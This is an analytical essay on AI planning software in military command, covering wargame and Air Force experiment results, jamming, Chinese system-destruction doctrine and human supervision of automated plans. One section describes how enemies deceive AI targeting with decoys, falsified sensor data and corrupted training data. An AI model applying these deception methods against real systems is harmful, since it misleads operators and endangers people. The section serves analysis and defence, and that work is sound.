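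Someone still has to judge how uncertain the inputs are. For the destroyer, holding back one interceptor is better if the chance of a third missile exceeds 30%. The software can calculate that threshold exactly, but the ship's intelligence staff have to estimate how likely the enemy is to have another missile.

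## How human and machine planners have compared in tests

Human staffs also misjudge the enemy and misremember data, so the faults of planning software have to be compared with the mistakes people would make on the same problem. Most of the public evidence comes from two series of American tests. Clark and colleagues ran three wargames for DARPA and published the results in 2020, and the US Air Force began experiments with working software in 2025. The wargames compared two kinds of force as well as two ways of planning, whereas the Air Force experiments compared only the planning.

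### Three wargames with two kinds of force

Clark and colleagues ran their games at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, and set them in about 2035. In the first, a US task force had to evacuate civilians and help the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, a regional power was attacking US allies, and the task force had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and find nuclear material. In the third and hardest, the enemy had long-range radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, with ships and submarines offshore, and the task force had to break up this network.

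Two teams played on the American side, with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The traditional team had the force the Pentagon planned to buy, and it drew up its plans by hand. The Mosaic team had many smaller elements and some traditional ships and aircraft. Its command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells, each with a third of the small elements and a simple stand-in for the planning software. Each turn covered two to six hours of fighting, and each cell or team took its turns at its own pace.

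The Mosaic cells issued their orders sooner than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment, whereas the traditional team had to assign every unit and work out the tactics itself. The Mosaic team also carried out more actions at once. In the third game, three-quarters of the groups of units it formed scored higher for complexity than three-quarters of the traditional team's.

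Both teams began the third game by attacking across the whole region at once. The traditional team soon lost so many of its few, expensive units that it had to pursue one objective at a time. The Mosaic team spread its force thinly at first, concentrated it against the main missile sites, and then spread it out again to stop the enemy from recovering. It reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases, while the traditional team was still attacking missile launchers in the third. The Mosaic team lost more platforms, but they cost less than a third as much as those the traditional team lost.

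The difference in cost probably comes more from the force than from the software, because losing drones costs less than losing destroyers, whoever drew up the plan. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed a traditional team with planning software and a Mosaic team without it. Clark and colleagues suggest that a simulation tool might have sped up the traditional team, but the team would still have had to assemble its groups of units by hand.

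*Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces*, a study by the research organisation RAND, examines separately some of the factors that the wargames combined. It uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which each unit follows its own rules, to explore three features of a Mosaic force: how far it splits its capabilities among smaller platforms, how varied the mix is, and how quickly commanders can combine what they need. Such a model can help show which feature matters most, but it does not test how well people plan.

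In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions by delegating. Its returning players left more of the tactics to subordinate units, in the spirit of mission command, and spent their own time on the overall plan. But as the team's losses grew, its tactics needed more attention, and it spent so long planning the fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth. Delegation therefore partly made up for the lack of software until the battle became intense. This is some support for the weaker claim, although it comes from one team in one game.

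The Mosaic team also had more people in total, and its three cells could plan in parallel. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the extra actions. They add that the traditional team's smaller size could have helped it, since fewer people had to agree.

The games assumed that the hard technical problems had been solved: the planning software worked, the unmanned vehicles were capable enough, and all the Mosaic units could exchange data, although the enemy did some jamming. The results therefore show what such a force could do if its technology worked. Supply was also easy. The scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so most traditional units could carry what they needed, and the players treated small elements as expendable once deployed.

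### What an opponent who adapts could change

The organisers of these games scripted the enemy's actions and decided each turn whether to change them, instead of having a live team play the enemy. This let them concentrate on developing the concept, but it meant no enemy commander was trying to work out what the Mosaic team would do next.

Another RAND study, *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021), uses a standard problem from game theory. In a Colonel Blotto game, two opponents divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whichever side sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it.

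A plan that beats a scripted enemy can lose to one that chooses its own moves. Suppose two navies are fighting over three islands. The enemy has three destroyers, each with a strength of 2, and the other side has six armed boats, each with a strength of 1. If the enemy's script sends one destroyer to each island, the boats can win two islands by sending three boats to the first and three to the second. But an enemy who expects this can send two destroyers to the first island and one to the third, and win both. The boats can still be divided in more ways than the destroyers, but their commander has to be unpredictable to benefit from this. Planning software that always finds the best answer to the enemy's past behavior could itself become predictable.

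The score that players used to compare plans had a related weakness. INFORMS (2019), a professional society for operations research, published a description of the planning tool Mosaic Controller, which rated forces with a version of Lanchester's model, an old set of equations for how quickly two forces destroy each other. The model can estimate losses, but it has no term for surprising an enemy commander into a bad decision, which is the main benefit supporters of Mosaic Warfare hope for.

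### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write or adapt planning tools. Battle managers, the military personnel who direct aircraft and other units during a fight, then try the tools in a simulation. A May 2026 event that joined several tools was called MASH, with the M standing for "Multi".

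| Event | Date | What the software had to do |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | List the actions that are possible, permitted and desirable against a target or other object |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Rank the weapon systems available for a target |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Produce complete courses of action |
| MASH | May 2026 | Do all three in sequence |
| Summer DASH | July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and produce courses of action |

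In DASH 1, four companies and an Air Force coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers, who handled one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the colonel who led the experiment said that average decision time fell to a seventh with the software. The colonel also said that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. It made about as many errors as people did.

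Because the unaided scenario came first, practice may explain some of the improvement. Researchers usually control for this by having half the crews start with the tools. Also, if the software responded to more than twice as many problems, tripling the number of valid solutions means it produced less than one and a half times as many per problem.

Only the speed figure clearly measures people and software working together, since the colonel attributed the extra responses and solutions to the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address. That claims more than the colonel did, because a person still has to choose among the software's answers.

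### How DASH 2 produced a factor of 400

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the part of DASH 2, an Air Force wargame, that a reporter watched. Six companies and an Air Force team tested their tools with battle managers in 45-minute simulations. Choosing a weapon system could mean finding a combination, such as two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence and a data link to connect them. The options also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyberattacks. One sergeant said he would normally think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

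The best-known speed figure comes from Major General Robert Claude. He told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a ratio:

people: 16 × 60 / 3 = 320 seconds per plan

software: 8 / 10 = 0.8 seconds per plan

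320 / 0.8 = 400

The factor of 400 is arithmetically correct, but it compares how many plans each side produced per second, and a commander can carry out only one plan for a task. The wait for a set of options fell by a factor of 120, from 960 seconds to eight. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the experiments, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the software made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. He may have been measuring a different part of the process, but the Air Force has not published the timings needed to check this.

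Claude's figures also exclude the time a person needs to check the plans. If a battle manager spent 30 seconds on each of the ten plans, the whole process would take a little over five minutes, still only about a third of the time the human staff needed.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. The software ranked them, so nobody had to read them all. If a battle manager looks only at the top five, the other 295 help only by giving the software more to choose from, and the quality of the five depends on how well it ranks them.

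According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people. But Claude said that some of the software's plans were not completely viable because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human staff also produced many flawed plans, because two error rates can be similar and both high.

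One company's solutions were valid about 70% of the time. Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%. Even if people and software had the same 30% error rate, a staff that writes three plans would have about one bad one, while a tool that produces 6,000 would have 1,800. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch. Claude blamed the two-week deadline for some of the errors and expected an operational system to take longer to build.

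### The 97% and 48% in DASH 3

The most striking results came from DASH 3, in which British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians. The tasks included planning an airstrike, protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting, investigating a strange radio signal, and finding new bases for aircraft whose own base had been damaged. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one. Ohlund described the software as up to 90% faster, although going from 19 minutes to less than one cuts the time by about 95%.

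This comparison sets the best of several tools, at 97%, against the people in general, at 48%. The highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that tool is, because luck helps decide which tool comes first. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges marked 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 95%. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If all seven tools were only as good as the people, at 48%, the highest score would average about 63%. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human crew, or the typical tool with the typical crew.

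The test conditions were also unusually hard for the human planners. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. They had an hour to solve problems involving several military services. Most had trained for Air Force air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified imitations of their normal systems and data.

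People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles, jammers and their chances of success. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. Software has an advantage here, but it may not need to be AI. A searchable table of ranges and probabilities, or a simple program that rejects a plan when an aircraft lacks the fuel for it, might have prevented some of the human mistakes. A trial with a third group of planners who had only such aids would show how much the AI added.

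The company with the 97% tool had prepared the briefing for its software. Ohlund said the company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages. In a war, someone would have to do this again whenever the data changed, and the comparison of 19 minutes with one doesn't include that work. A staff could do much of it in peacetime for its own weapons, but would have less time to prepare data about an enemy jammer that first appeared that morning.

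Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. This does not necessarily contradict the errors in DASH 2, because a plan can use only true facts and still fail by sending the wrong sensor. A model is also less likely to invent facts when it is told to rely on a fixed set of checked data. The organisers added weather to DASH 3 by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the exercise was a weak test for the kind of mistake Claude had described.

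The Air Force judged the plans itself and has not published them, the scoring rules or the other tools' scores. It also does not say in its accounts whether the judges knew which plans came from software. "Viable and tactically valid" is a limited standard, because a valid plan can still lose to an enemy who anticipates it, and no opposing team tried to defeat these plans.

The published tests scored people and software separately, but not people using the software. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that she expects the combination to outperform either alone. She may be right, since one lieutenant in DASH 3 called some of the software's output "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. But a tired crew could also make a good plan worse by changing it, or approve a bad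 one, and the only way to measure how often each happens is to score people and software together.

Even with generous allowances for all this, DASH 3 supports the weaker claim that people who have an hour to combine unfamiliar units from several services will probably plan much better with software. It does not support the stronger claim, because if software produces a plan in one minute where people needed 19, a commander with 19 minutes has 18 left to examine it.

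### Joining the tools together

Producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force lists for developing a plan that units can carry out. If software does every step and gets each one right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will get all 13 right only 67% of the time. People can check the results between steps, but checking uses up some of the time saved.

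MASH was the first of these experiments to connect several steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how each tool's output became the next tool's input, with software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passing data between different companies' products. This was partly a test of whether the products would work together, and the organisers reported that they did.

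Adam Sochia, an Air Force captain, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per task. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week to practise. But it may be closer than the factor of 400 to what a staff would actually gain, because it covers finished tasks, including the work done by people.

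The battle managers in MASH also served as expert evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. The number and quality of the plans rose markedly in the second week. Developing software this way is sensible, but because the evaluators had helped to shape the tools, a later trial with crews new to the software would be better evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the data were still being analyzed and that the early trends resembled those of the previous experiments.

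The next DASH took place in July 2026, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement while it was working. The research laboratory's software measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force should have the figures for a direct comparison. It released its account on 8 September, according to Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026). Henley's article, the fuller version, gives no figures for speed or validity.

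Ohlund said this experiment focused on game theory, and that the series is moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score. On the simpler problems, a judge could reject a plan because an aircraft lacked the range. When two feasible plans carry different risks, the judge has to decide which risk was worth taking, and experienced officers may disagree. Playing both plans many times against a live opponent would be a better test than measuring the percentage of valid plans.

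### A language model on an army staff

The US Army War College has tried a general-purpose language model in its wargames, with less encouraging results. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game for officers on a course about running an army headquarters for a whole region. One team used Donovan, a system from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first plan looked sound but required more resources than the team had. The players built on it for half an hour before they recognised the problem, and they nearly lost the game because of the delay.

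The best tool in DASH 3 had a checked set of data that its developers had spent time preparing, whereas the War College team asked a general model for a plan and got one that did not account for its resources. Wilcox and Metcalf also report that earlier experiments at the college found language models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long discussions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at calculation. Developers can also have them call other tools for it. The War College failure is therefore better evidence against using a chatbot alone as a planner than against planning software in general.

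The other example is from an exercise for army strategists earlier that month, in which students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They settled on a much less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended. But the students did not consider what the crisis might mean for Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention, and the model's output did not cover it either. The instructor had to point this out.

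Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models by design cannot make the kind of inference an unprecedented situation requires. One exercise is too little evidence for that, particularly as the students missed Taiwan too, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that a staff that wants software to find gaps in its thinking may need to ask explicitly what the briefing has left out, since the model did not correct the students' omission.

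## What happens when communications fail or the network is attacked

Units can't carry out a plan if their orders never reach them. Clark and colleagues assumed in their wargames that at least one unit in each Mosaic force would hear from its commander periodically and that neighbouring units could relay messages, but an enemy would try to prevent both.

### Why the links matter

Suppose a kill chain has five steps. A radar detects a missile, a link carries the track, a command post decides, a second link carries the order, and an interceptor hits the missile. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time.

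Now suppose that each step has two independent alternatives, such as two radars or two command posts. Both fail only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so each step works 99% of the time and the whole sequence works 0.99⁵ = 95% of the time. With n steps and k alternatives at each, all working with probability p, the chance of success is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

If the same equipment were arranged as two separate chains, each chain would work 59% of the time, and at least one would work 1 − 0.41² = 83% of the time. The improvement from 83% to 95% comes entirely from the ability to combine one chain's radar with the other's command post.

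The 95% figure assumes that failures are independent, but units that share a part can fail together. If every unit gets its assignments from one planning server, and the server works 90% of the time, the figure falls to 86%. Adding a third alternative at every step would raise it to just under 90%, but no number of extra radars could raise it above 90%.

Shared software has a similar effect. If both command posts run the same version, a fault that stops one will probably stop the other. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A force that sends one update to all its drones takes the same risk. If the two alternatives at every step always fail together, the chance of success returns to 59%.

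With a shared data format, one badly formed message can confuse every unit that receives it. STITCHES does not need a single format, but connecting 26 elements with the minimum of 25 translations leaves no spare path, so losing any one translation splits the network in two. Engineers can write extra translations, at extra cost. Common standards make a force easier to recombine, but also easier to disable than a more varied one. Clark and colleagues relied on variety for their radio links, assuming that messages could take another path if the enemy jammed one type of signal.

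Attacks make peacetime reliability figures misleading. A planning server that breaks down 1% of the time in exercises may be the first thing an enemy tries to destroy.

### Fitting command to the surviving links

Network-centric plans start with the chain of command, and engineers must build a network that lets a regional commander reach every unit. Clark and colleagues suspect that such a network is unachievable and unaffordable, and suggest that this is partly why the Pentagon's attempts to build one have failed. They propose context-centric command instead, in which software groups units under whichever commander can reach them.

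Suppose jamming cuts the admiral off from nine elements in the north. A lieutenant on a patrol boat can still reach four radar drones and three missile vessels, so the software puts them under her command. It leaves out the ninth element, a vessel with a slow and unreliable connection. With the boat as the command post, she has 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 possible kill chains. The lieutenant writes the tasks, the units bid for them, and she chooses a course of action. The northern group and the admiral's group exchange data whenever they regain contact.

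Until then, the software in each group uses its own sensors and a model to predict what the other group is doing. But if a missile flies between the groups and each group's software predicts that the other will fire, neither group fires. Agreeing on a boundary in advance, with each group responsible for its own side, would prevent most such mistakes without any prediction.

The admiral has intelligence officers to estimate the enemy's strength and supply officers to say how long the fuel will last. The lieutenant has to estimate the enemy's strength, set priorities and choose an acceptable level of risk by herself, based on what the admiral wanted when they last spoke. The software does much of the staff's arithmetic but doesn't replace its knowledge, and nobody else is there to notice a bad proposal. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to examine the software's proposals closely at first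 and to accept them more readily once it has a good record. But a record from exercises with good communications may be a poor guide to how the software performs on old or missing data.

Players in the wargames wanted to know how much communication each proposed plan required and how much the software predicted would be available. This would help the lieutenant reject a clever plan that fails if one drone loses contact. Clark and colleagues also suggest giving individual units more autonomy, so that they need only simple instructions and the coordinating software can be less sophisticated.

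CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) makes a similar proposal. CNAS expects the enemy to strike first and wants US forces to be able to fight without contact with higher headquarters. Commanders would authorise selected people or machines to choose and carry out their own plans when contact fails. CNAS describes this as a way of commanding rather than a technology.

The proposal relies on everyone sharing the commander's intent and a common picture of the battle. The intent may stay valid for a day, but the picture goes out of date much sooner. An enemy ship that can travel at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 55 kilometres of its last known position after an hour, and anywhere in an area nearly the size of Germany after six.

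### Chinese plans for attacking a system of systems

*Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND survey of Chinese military books, journals and newspapers, found that PLA authors had written extensively about systems of systems since the late 1990s. They drew lessons from the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999, which Yugoslavia lost with its forces relatively intact. They concluded that modern war is a "systems confrontation", and that a side can win by paralysing its enemy's system without annihilating its troops, an approach they call system destruction warfare.

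Some papers write 1 + 1 > 2 to express that the parts of a force achieve more together than separately. They write 1 + 1 < 2 for a force that has lost an important part, because the other parts depend on it.

Engstrom identifies four types of target, in rough order of importance, though PLA authors still debate the details. The right-hand column of the table applies his account to a force that relies on planning software.

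| Target | Example of an attack | Likely effect on the force |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Cutting the data links to command posts | The software plans with old data, and its orders do not arrive |
| Essential elements | Disabling reconnaissance | Many possible kill chains disappear at once |
| Architecture | Destroying sites across the command or weapons network | The force loses capacity gradually, and the enemy needs many accurate strikes |
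| Timing and tempo | Destroying a weapon just before it receives its order to fire | The software has to notice the loss, choose another weapon and start again |

Planning software should cope well with attacks on timing, because a solver can find a replacement for a lost weapon in seconds, while a staff might take several minutes. But it needs working communication links to receive the report of the loss and to send the new order to the replacement. An enemy who cuts those links first therefore disables the best defence against attacks on timing.

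Splitting the force into more elements also has a mixed effect. Engstrom writes that an attack on the architecture must hit many targets, and a force with more elements would increase that number. This protects the elements but gives the enemy another reason to attack the links and servers they share.

*Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), from the US Army's training command (TRADOC), describes how the PLA would attack command systems first, then advanced weapons and support systems, and finally try to undermine morale. It could find command posts by their electronic signatures. This is a problem for a composable force because every bid or position report a unit transmits might reveal its location.

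*How China Fights Against a U.S. Army Brigade Combat Team* (2026), by T2COM G2, another US Army organisation, applies the idea to an American brigade defending against a Chinese one. Space, cyber and electronic warfare forces would help the Chinese brigade disrupt the American side's command and communications. *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare*, a later RAND study by Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues, uses systems warfare to examine how China sees its military balance with the US.

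Analysts differ on how well the PLA could carry this out. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) warns that it could soon have highly resilient command systems and exploit weaknesses in American and NATO ones. In *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a briefing for the US National Defense University, Wuthnow (2026) also judges that the PLA is in a stronger position to wage system destruction warfare, but he points to a culture of micromanagement and consensus decisions, and officers with little experience outside their own specialism. These problems would make it harder to coordinate a jammer, a cyberattack and a missile strike to the minute, or to adapt when one of them fails.

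The Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) says that AI could help the PLA find weak points in an opponent's system and recommend strikes on them. It also finds that PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut to make up for a lack of combat experience, and that this may hide problems in training and cooperation between services.

Outsiders know less about current Chinese doctrine than the number of recent publications suggests. Engstrom warned in 2018 that many of the systems he described were still aspirations. Wuthnow's list of targets comes from Engstrom, so it is not independent evidence. The online journal War on the Rocks reports that the PLA is no longer updating or releasing some of the major texts that scholars relied on.

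### Deceiving the planner

An enemy can also leave the network running and feed it false information. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert in which the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the decoys as targets, and Blue fired at them and thought it had destroyed Red's artillery. The firing revealed the positions of Blue's own guns, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. Dummy guns fooled people long before computers existed, and the account does not show how much of Blue's mistake was due to the AI.

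The PLA's newspaper described "counter-AI warfare" in May 2025 as attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on data include falsifying sensor readings and corrupting training examples. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. An army can attack computing power by striking data centres, or by flooding the area with signals that the enemy's computers waste time processing.

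An enemy can deceive even a planner that works perfectly. In the earlier example, two missiles were aimed at the transport (valued at 10) and an escort (6), and the destroyer's best plan for its three interceptors left an expected damage of 2.7. Now suppose the enemy adds decoys that look like missiles aimed at other ships valued at 10 each.

| Decoys | What the software fires at | Real expected damage |
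|---|---|---|
| 0 | Transport's missile twice, escort's missile once | 2.7 |
| 1 | Both missiles and the decoy, once each | 4.8 |
| 2 | Transport's missile and both decoys, once each | 9.0 |

Two decoys more than triple the expected damage, even though the solver has found the best plan for the data it received. Suspecting a decoy may not help much, because the 30% threshold for holding back an interceptor applies here too. The destroyer should fire at a doubtful track unless the chance that it is real is below 30%.

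Linking the force can make deception harder or easier. If a decoy has a 20% chance of fooling each of three units' sensors, and the sensors fail independently, it will fool all three less than 1% of the time. But if two of the units only repeat the first unit's track, all three will report the decoy as real 20% of the time, and operators may be more confident because three units agree. In a crisis, a false track that spreads this way could start fighting that neither side wants. Software therefore needs to record where each track came from as well as how many units report it.

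In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper for the Australian Defence College, Layton (2021) expected that AI's main use in combat over the short to medium term would be to "find and fool". He thought AI was better and much faster than people at finding objects hidden in clutter, but could be fooled in various ways. An army could therefore gain from AI both when searching for the enemy and when hiding from the enemy's AI.

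The PLA also worries about its own software. Its newspaper warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on technology, and recommended training them to judge when to overrule it. Defense One recommends that US forces include decoys in every major exercise, monitor their models for unusual behaviour and keep safe fallbacks. Such practice is useful, but an officer needs some independent evidence to recognise bad advice. If the lieutenant's screen shows the same false track that the software used, she has little reason to object.

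### What jamming has automated in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio and satellite navigation heavily. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio using its camera feed, and often loses the signal near the target, where jamming may be strongest and hills or buildings block the transmission. Developers on both sides have therefore automated the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. Some drones also navigate without satellites by comparing the camera image with stored images of the ground.

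The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in a March 2025 study that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. The estimate is rough, but even half the estimated gain would give an army reason to want the software.

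In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. Its security service said that when some of the drones lost contact, they continued along planned routes with the help of AI. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. Selecting a target goes much further than following one a pilot has chosen. But the description comes from Russia's enemy, and examining a drone's components cannot establish how often or how well it selects targets in combat.

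Jamming does not always lead to automation. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact.

### Lost links and the case for AI management

Most of these drones have one pilot and attack one target. The decision is simple, but developers have automated the drones because jamming can cut them off from their pilots. Jamming is therefore a reason to let machines act alone regardless of how many elements a force has or how many ways a commander can combine them. This makes Ukraine the wrong evidence for the claim that battles have become too complex for people.

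Lost links also disable a central AI manager as easily as a human headquarters. In some cases the AI will have trouble sooner, because it needs more data. Suppose software manages 1,000 drones, each of which reports its position, fuel and weapons in 200 bytes every second. Together the reports take up 1.6 million bits per second. If jamming reduces the connection to 10,000 bits per second, each drone can report only once every 160 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels almost five kilometres in that time. A 100-word written order, which a good subordinate could act on all day, would take about half a second to send over the same connection.

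Developers can put a copy of the software on every unit so that the force doesn't rely on a central manager. But a copy that has lost contact can plan only for the units it can reach, so its task is much smaller than the one that was supposed to overwhelm people. The lieutenant has 12 kill chains to consider, compared with 480 for the undivided force. Software would still help her because she has no staff, which supports the weaker claim.

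When an unmanned vessel loses contact with everyone, it has no officer aboard to take command and nobody can supervise it, so this case better supports the stronger claim. Commanders can still decide beforehand whether the vessel should return, wait or attack, and what it may attack, but they cannot tell it if the situation changes. For example, a vessel that lost contact at eleven may attack at one even if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at noon.

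British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. A crew that has lost contact may notice that the enemy has stopped shooting and wonder why, but an unmanned vessel may not. Its commander can set its permission to attack to expire after a period without contact, such as 30 minutes. A short limit reduces the risk of an attack after a ceasefire, but it also lets an enemy stop the vessel from attacking by jamming its communications for half an hour.

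## What human supervision consists of once software proposes the plan

People can supervise software before it acts, while it acts or afterwards, and the timing affects which mistakes they can catch. A permission to attack that expires after 30 minutes is a form of supervision, even though nobody is watching when it expires.

| Form of supervision | What the person must know | Time needed | What the person cannot catch |
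|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the target is, what is near it and why the software chose it | Seconds to minutes for each action | False data that the person also sees, and better options that the software left out |
| Vetoing within a time limit | The same, plus which actions are about to happen | No more than the limit allows | Anything the person does not reach in time |
| Setting aims and limits in advance | How the software will interpret them, and what situations may arise | Hours or days before the operation | Situations that nobody foresaw |
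| Monitoring patterns across many actions | What normal behaviour looks like | Short looks throughout the operation | A single rare error, or a fault present from the start |
| Reviewing afterwards | What really happened, preferably from evidence the software did not supply | Minutes to hours for each case | Nothing in time to prevent the first damage |

Approval and veto have opposite effects when the supervisor is overloaded, though they may look alike on a screen. Suppose the software proposes a shot every 10 seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to check each one, so two-thirds of the shots go unchecked. If every shot needs approval, the unchecked shots are not fired and some real missiles may get through, whereas if the officer only has a veto, the unchecked shots are fired anyway. A commander who chooses between these arrangements is deciding which mistake the force should make when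 its staff cannot keep up.

Limits set in advance don't have this problem, but they depend on the software recognising when they apply. An order not to fire at anything transmitting a civilian signal protects an airliner only if its transmitter works and the ship's equipment reads the signal correctly.

Monitoring patterns takes less time than checking individual shots. If the software usually labels 10 contacts an hour as hostile and suddenly labels 30, an officer can see that something has changed without examining any of them. But a real attack would cause the same jump, so the officer still has to find out whether the software or the enemy is responsible.

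A review after the battle can be much more thorough, although a small sample may miss the software's errors. If 1% of the software's actions were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have a 40% chance of including at least one error. The staff would need to examine about 300 actions to have a 95% chance. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 hours, which a staff can manage between operations but not during one.

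### Checking 6,000 options

Two of the tools in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each option would need nearly 17 hours to look at one tool's output. Ten seconds is too short to check the fuel, the weather and what lies near the target. At a more realistic two minutes per option, a person would need about ten hours to review the 300 or so options for a single problem.

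A person or a program therefore has to filter the options before an officer sees them. The officer can examine a shortlist of five in ten minutes, but the choice of which five to include then shapes the decision.

If the software ranks plans for dealing with a coastal radar by how likely they are to destroy it, the top five might all be airstrikes with slightly different aircraft. A plan to jam the radar for an hour while the transport passes could be fortieth, even though it would serve the admiral's purpose and kill nobody. The officer can reject four of the top five after careful thought and still never consider jamming.

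A filter that showed the best plan of each kind would help, although someone would have to decide what counts as a different kind. Staff could also inspect a random sample of the rejected plans. If a tenth of them were better than anything on the officer's list, a sample of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one of these better plans. If time were short, the inspection would come too late to improve the current decision, but it could show that the filter needed changing.

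### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). An officer makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alarm, and an error of commission by following wrong advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject software's advice despite good reason to rely on it.

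More accurate software does not necessarily lead to fewer wrong decisions, because people may check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and the officer catches nine errors in ten, 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If an improved version is wrong only 2% of the time, but the officer checks less carefully and catches half the errors, 1% of the final decisions are still wrong.

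A supervisor who distrusts good software can do more harm than one who does nothing. If 970 of 1,000 plans are sound, an officer who spoils 5% of the sound ones and corrects half of the bad ones adds about 49 bad plans and removes 15.

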